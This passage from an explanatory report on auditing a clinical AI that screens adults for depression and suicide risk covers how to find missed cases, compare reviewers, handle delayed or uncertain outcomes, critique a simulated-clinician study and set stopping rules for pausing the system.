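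Clinicians should know in advance that the clinic plants test cases. Managers should use the results to improve the process, not to punish individuals, or clinicians will put their effort into spotting the tests. An independent ethics committee should approve the plan, since the test cases take some clinic time away from patients.

### Finding the people the AI missed

The clinic's ordinary records cannot show how many of the 9,300 adults who got no call are depressed, because of the selective labels problem. Li and Wang describe the same gap for thyroid patients who never had surgery and point out that statistical weighting cannot create the missing outcomes.

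The direct solution is to offer full diagnostic interviews to a random sample of these adults. If 120 of the 9,300 are depressed, 300 interviews would find about four of them. The clinic could then conclude only that it had missed between about 30 and 310 people. With 100 interviews, it would have a 27% chance of finding none, and its managers might wrongly take that as evidence that it had missed few people.

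The clinic could instead sample more heavily from the adults just below the threshold. Of the next 700 adults on the list, 70 are depressed, compared with 50 of the remaining 8,600. If the clinic interviewed 150 from each group, it would find about 16 depressed adults instead of four. This would help much more in deciding whether to lower the threshold, but would hardly improve the precision of the estimated total number missed. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 8,600 low scorers, and the sample would include fewer of them than before. The clinic would also have to scale up the results from each group separately, or it would greatly overstate the number missed.

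Three hundred one-hour interviews would use most of the clinic's 350 hours for calls. A small clinic could spread the interviews over several years or share them with other clinics that use the same AI. It would also need to follow up with people who decline, since depression may make someone less likely to accept.

Misses are easier to count when the event usually appears in hospital records. At Vanderbilt, in settings where staff did not ask every patient about suicide, Walsh and colleagues found only two suicide attempts after the 23,589 lowest-scoring predictions. They needed no interviews, but their count excludes attempts that never reached the hospital's records.

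### Results by group and by reviewer

A system can work well on average but badly for one group. In Vanderbilt's highest-risk group, about 1 in 176 Black patients attempted suicide within 30 days, compared with 1 in 373 white patients. If that difference is real, Black patients must be at higher actual risk than white patients to be flagged at the same threshold. But only 18 Black patients in the whole study had a recorded attempt, so chance may explain some of the difference.

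Reassuring figures for small groups need the same caution. In the second silent trial by Kwong and colleagues, the model caught all six of the girls' kidneys that needed surgery, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity for girls could be as low as about 54%.

The quality of the review can also vary with the score. The ICO's *meaningful human involvement*, which examines automated recruitment, describes managers who weighed up high-scoring candidates but just clicked to confirm the rejection of low-scoring ones. A service should therefore compare the time reviewers spend and the errors they catch at different scores.

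Comparing individual reviewers takes even more data. If six clinicians shared the 1,000 cases in the audit, each would have seen only about ten in which their own initial judgement was right and the AI's output was wrong. A clinician who kept their judgement in six of those ten could have a true rate of doing so anywhere from 31% to 83%. Ranking clinicians on these figures would mostly reflect luck. It would be more useful to have two clinicians independently review some of the same cases and discuss why they differed.

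### When the truth is late or uncertain

A one-year prediction can look less accurate than it is until the year is up. If an AI flags 1,000 people in January and 60 of them attempt suicide over the next year, with the attempts spread evenly, the records will show only 15 attempts by April. The positive predictive value will then appear to be 1.5% instead of 6%. An audit of accuracy should therefore include only people whose full year has passed. Until then, the service can check things it can know sooner, such as whether a clinician reached the person and whether a second clinician agrees with the decision.

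Even a recorded event may need checking. Walsh and colleagues read the notes for every suicide attempt recorded in the hospital's diagnostic codes and confirmed more than 90% of them. In earlier work at the same hospital, with an older coding system, only 58% of coded attempts had been genuine. Reading these notes removes false records but does not find attempts that nobody coded.

The "truth" an AI is judged against is often another clinician's opinion. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, so their model was partly learning to predict surgeons' decisions. If the clinicians who do an audit's diagnostic interviews are wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the AI's mistakes, an AI that is right 88% of the time will appear to be right only 80% of the time. If the interviewers have seen the AI's output, they may repeat its mistakes and make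 it appear more accurate than it is.

The clinic can reduce both problems by having two clinicians assess each person in the audit without seeing the AI's output or the reviewer's decision. A third can settle disagreements. The auditor should report how often the first two agreed, and whether the results change when the audit includes only the cases they agreed on. If two experienced clinicians often disagree about the same people, a difference of half a percentage point between the AI and the reviewers means very little.

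### Simulated clinicians

Before recruiting clinicians, some researchers test a system with simulated ones. *SimClinician* used data from 276 interviews about depression and post-traumatic stress disorder to simulate 480,000 decisions. The simulated psychologists could accept the AI's rating, raise it, lower it or ask for more information, with probabilities the researchers had chosen.

The extra click for overrides raised acceptance by 23 percentage points, but the researchers had programmed the simulation to turn any sufficiently unlikely override into an acceptance when the click was required. The rise therefore reflects that rule and isn't evidence of how psychologists behave. The paper presents the rise as an improvement, although accepting more outputs is better only if they are right. It also argues that the click would not slow clinicians down because 95% of the simulated decisions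 took less than about 139 milliseconds, which is too short for a psychologist to read even one answer.

*SimClinician* warns against mistaking gains in a simulation for clinical benefits, and recommends a small pilot with real clinicians to correct the assumptions. Simulation is more useful for testing the tools. The paper also includes a program that operates the real dashboard in a web browser, which can reveal a broken button before a clinician encounters it. A clinic could test its audit in a similar way by simulating reviewers who keep exactly 60% of their correct judgements, then checking how many cases the audit needs to recover that figure.

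### What would stop the system

A service should decide before launch what would make it stop. Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can, in hindsight, defend almost any form of oversight as the best possible one. The ICO expects organisations to document the error rates they will tolerate, and suggests having a fallback for when reviewers find a serious fault. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, also call for criteria for withdrawing a system. There is little evidence on how well such rules work. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice.

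If the invented clinic screens its 10,000 adults over a year, it could begin with these rules:

| Warning sign | Trigger | First step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of adults flagged | 4 or fewer, or 25 or more, in a week | Pause the AI and check its data and version |
| Length of calls | Average below 20 minutes for two weeks | Add hours or screen fewer people |
| Right judgements kept | 27 or fewer of the last 60 | Stop showing clinicians the score |
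| Missed cases | 10 or more in 300 interviews with a random sample of uncalled adults | Pause the AI and review the threshold |
| Suicide or serious attempt after a closed case or no call | One | Review within days, and pause the AI if others may be at risk |

The clinic expects 13 or 14 flags a week. If nothing has changed, the count would fall outside the limits by chance only about once every three years. This rule would have caught the fault in Kwong and colleagues' model almost immediately, because the model flagged every kidney. It would not catch an AI that flagged the usual number of people but the wrong ones.

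The rule about right judgements can detect a change in the reviewers, such as growing deference or fatigue. If they still keep 60% of their right judgements, the rule gives a false alarm only about 1% of the time. If they keep only 40%, it detects the drop about four times in five. But finding 60 such judgements took 1,000 audited cases, and the clinic makes only 700 calls a year. The clinic therefore has to rely mainly on the faster signs and on practice sessions with planted errors to notice that its reviewers have stopped checking.

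After a pause, the clinic should run the corrected AI silently for several weeks before clinicians see its scores again.
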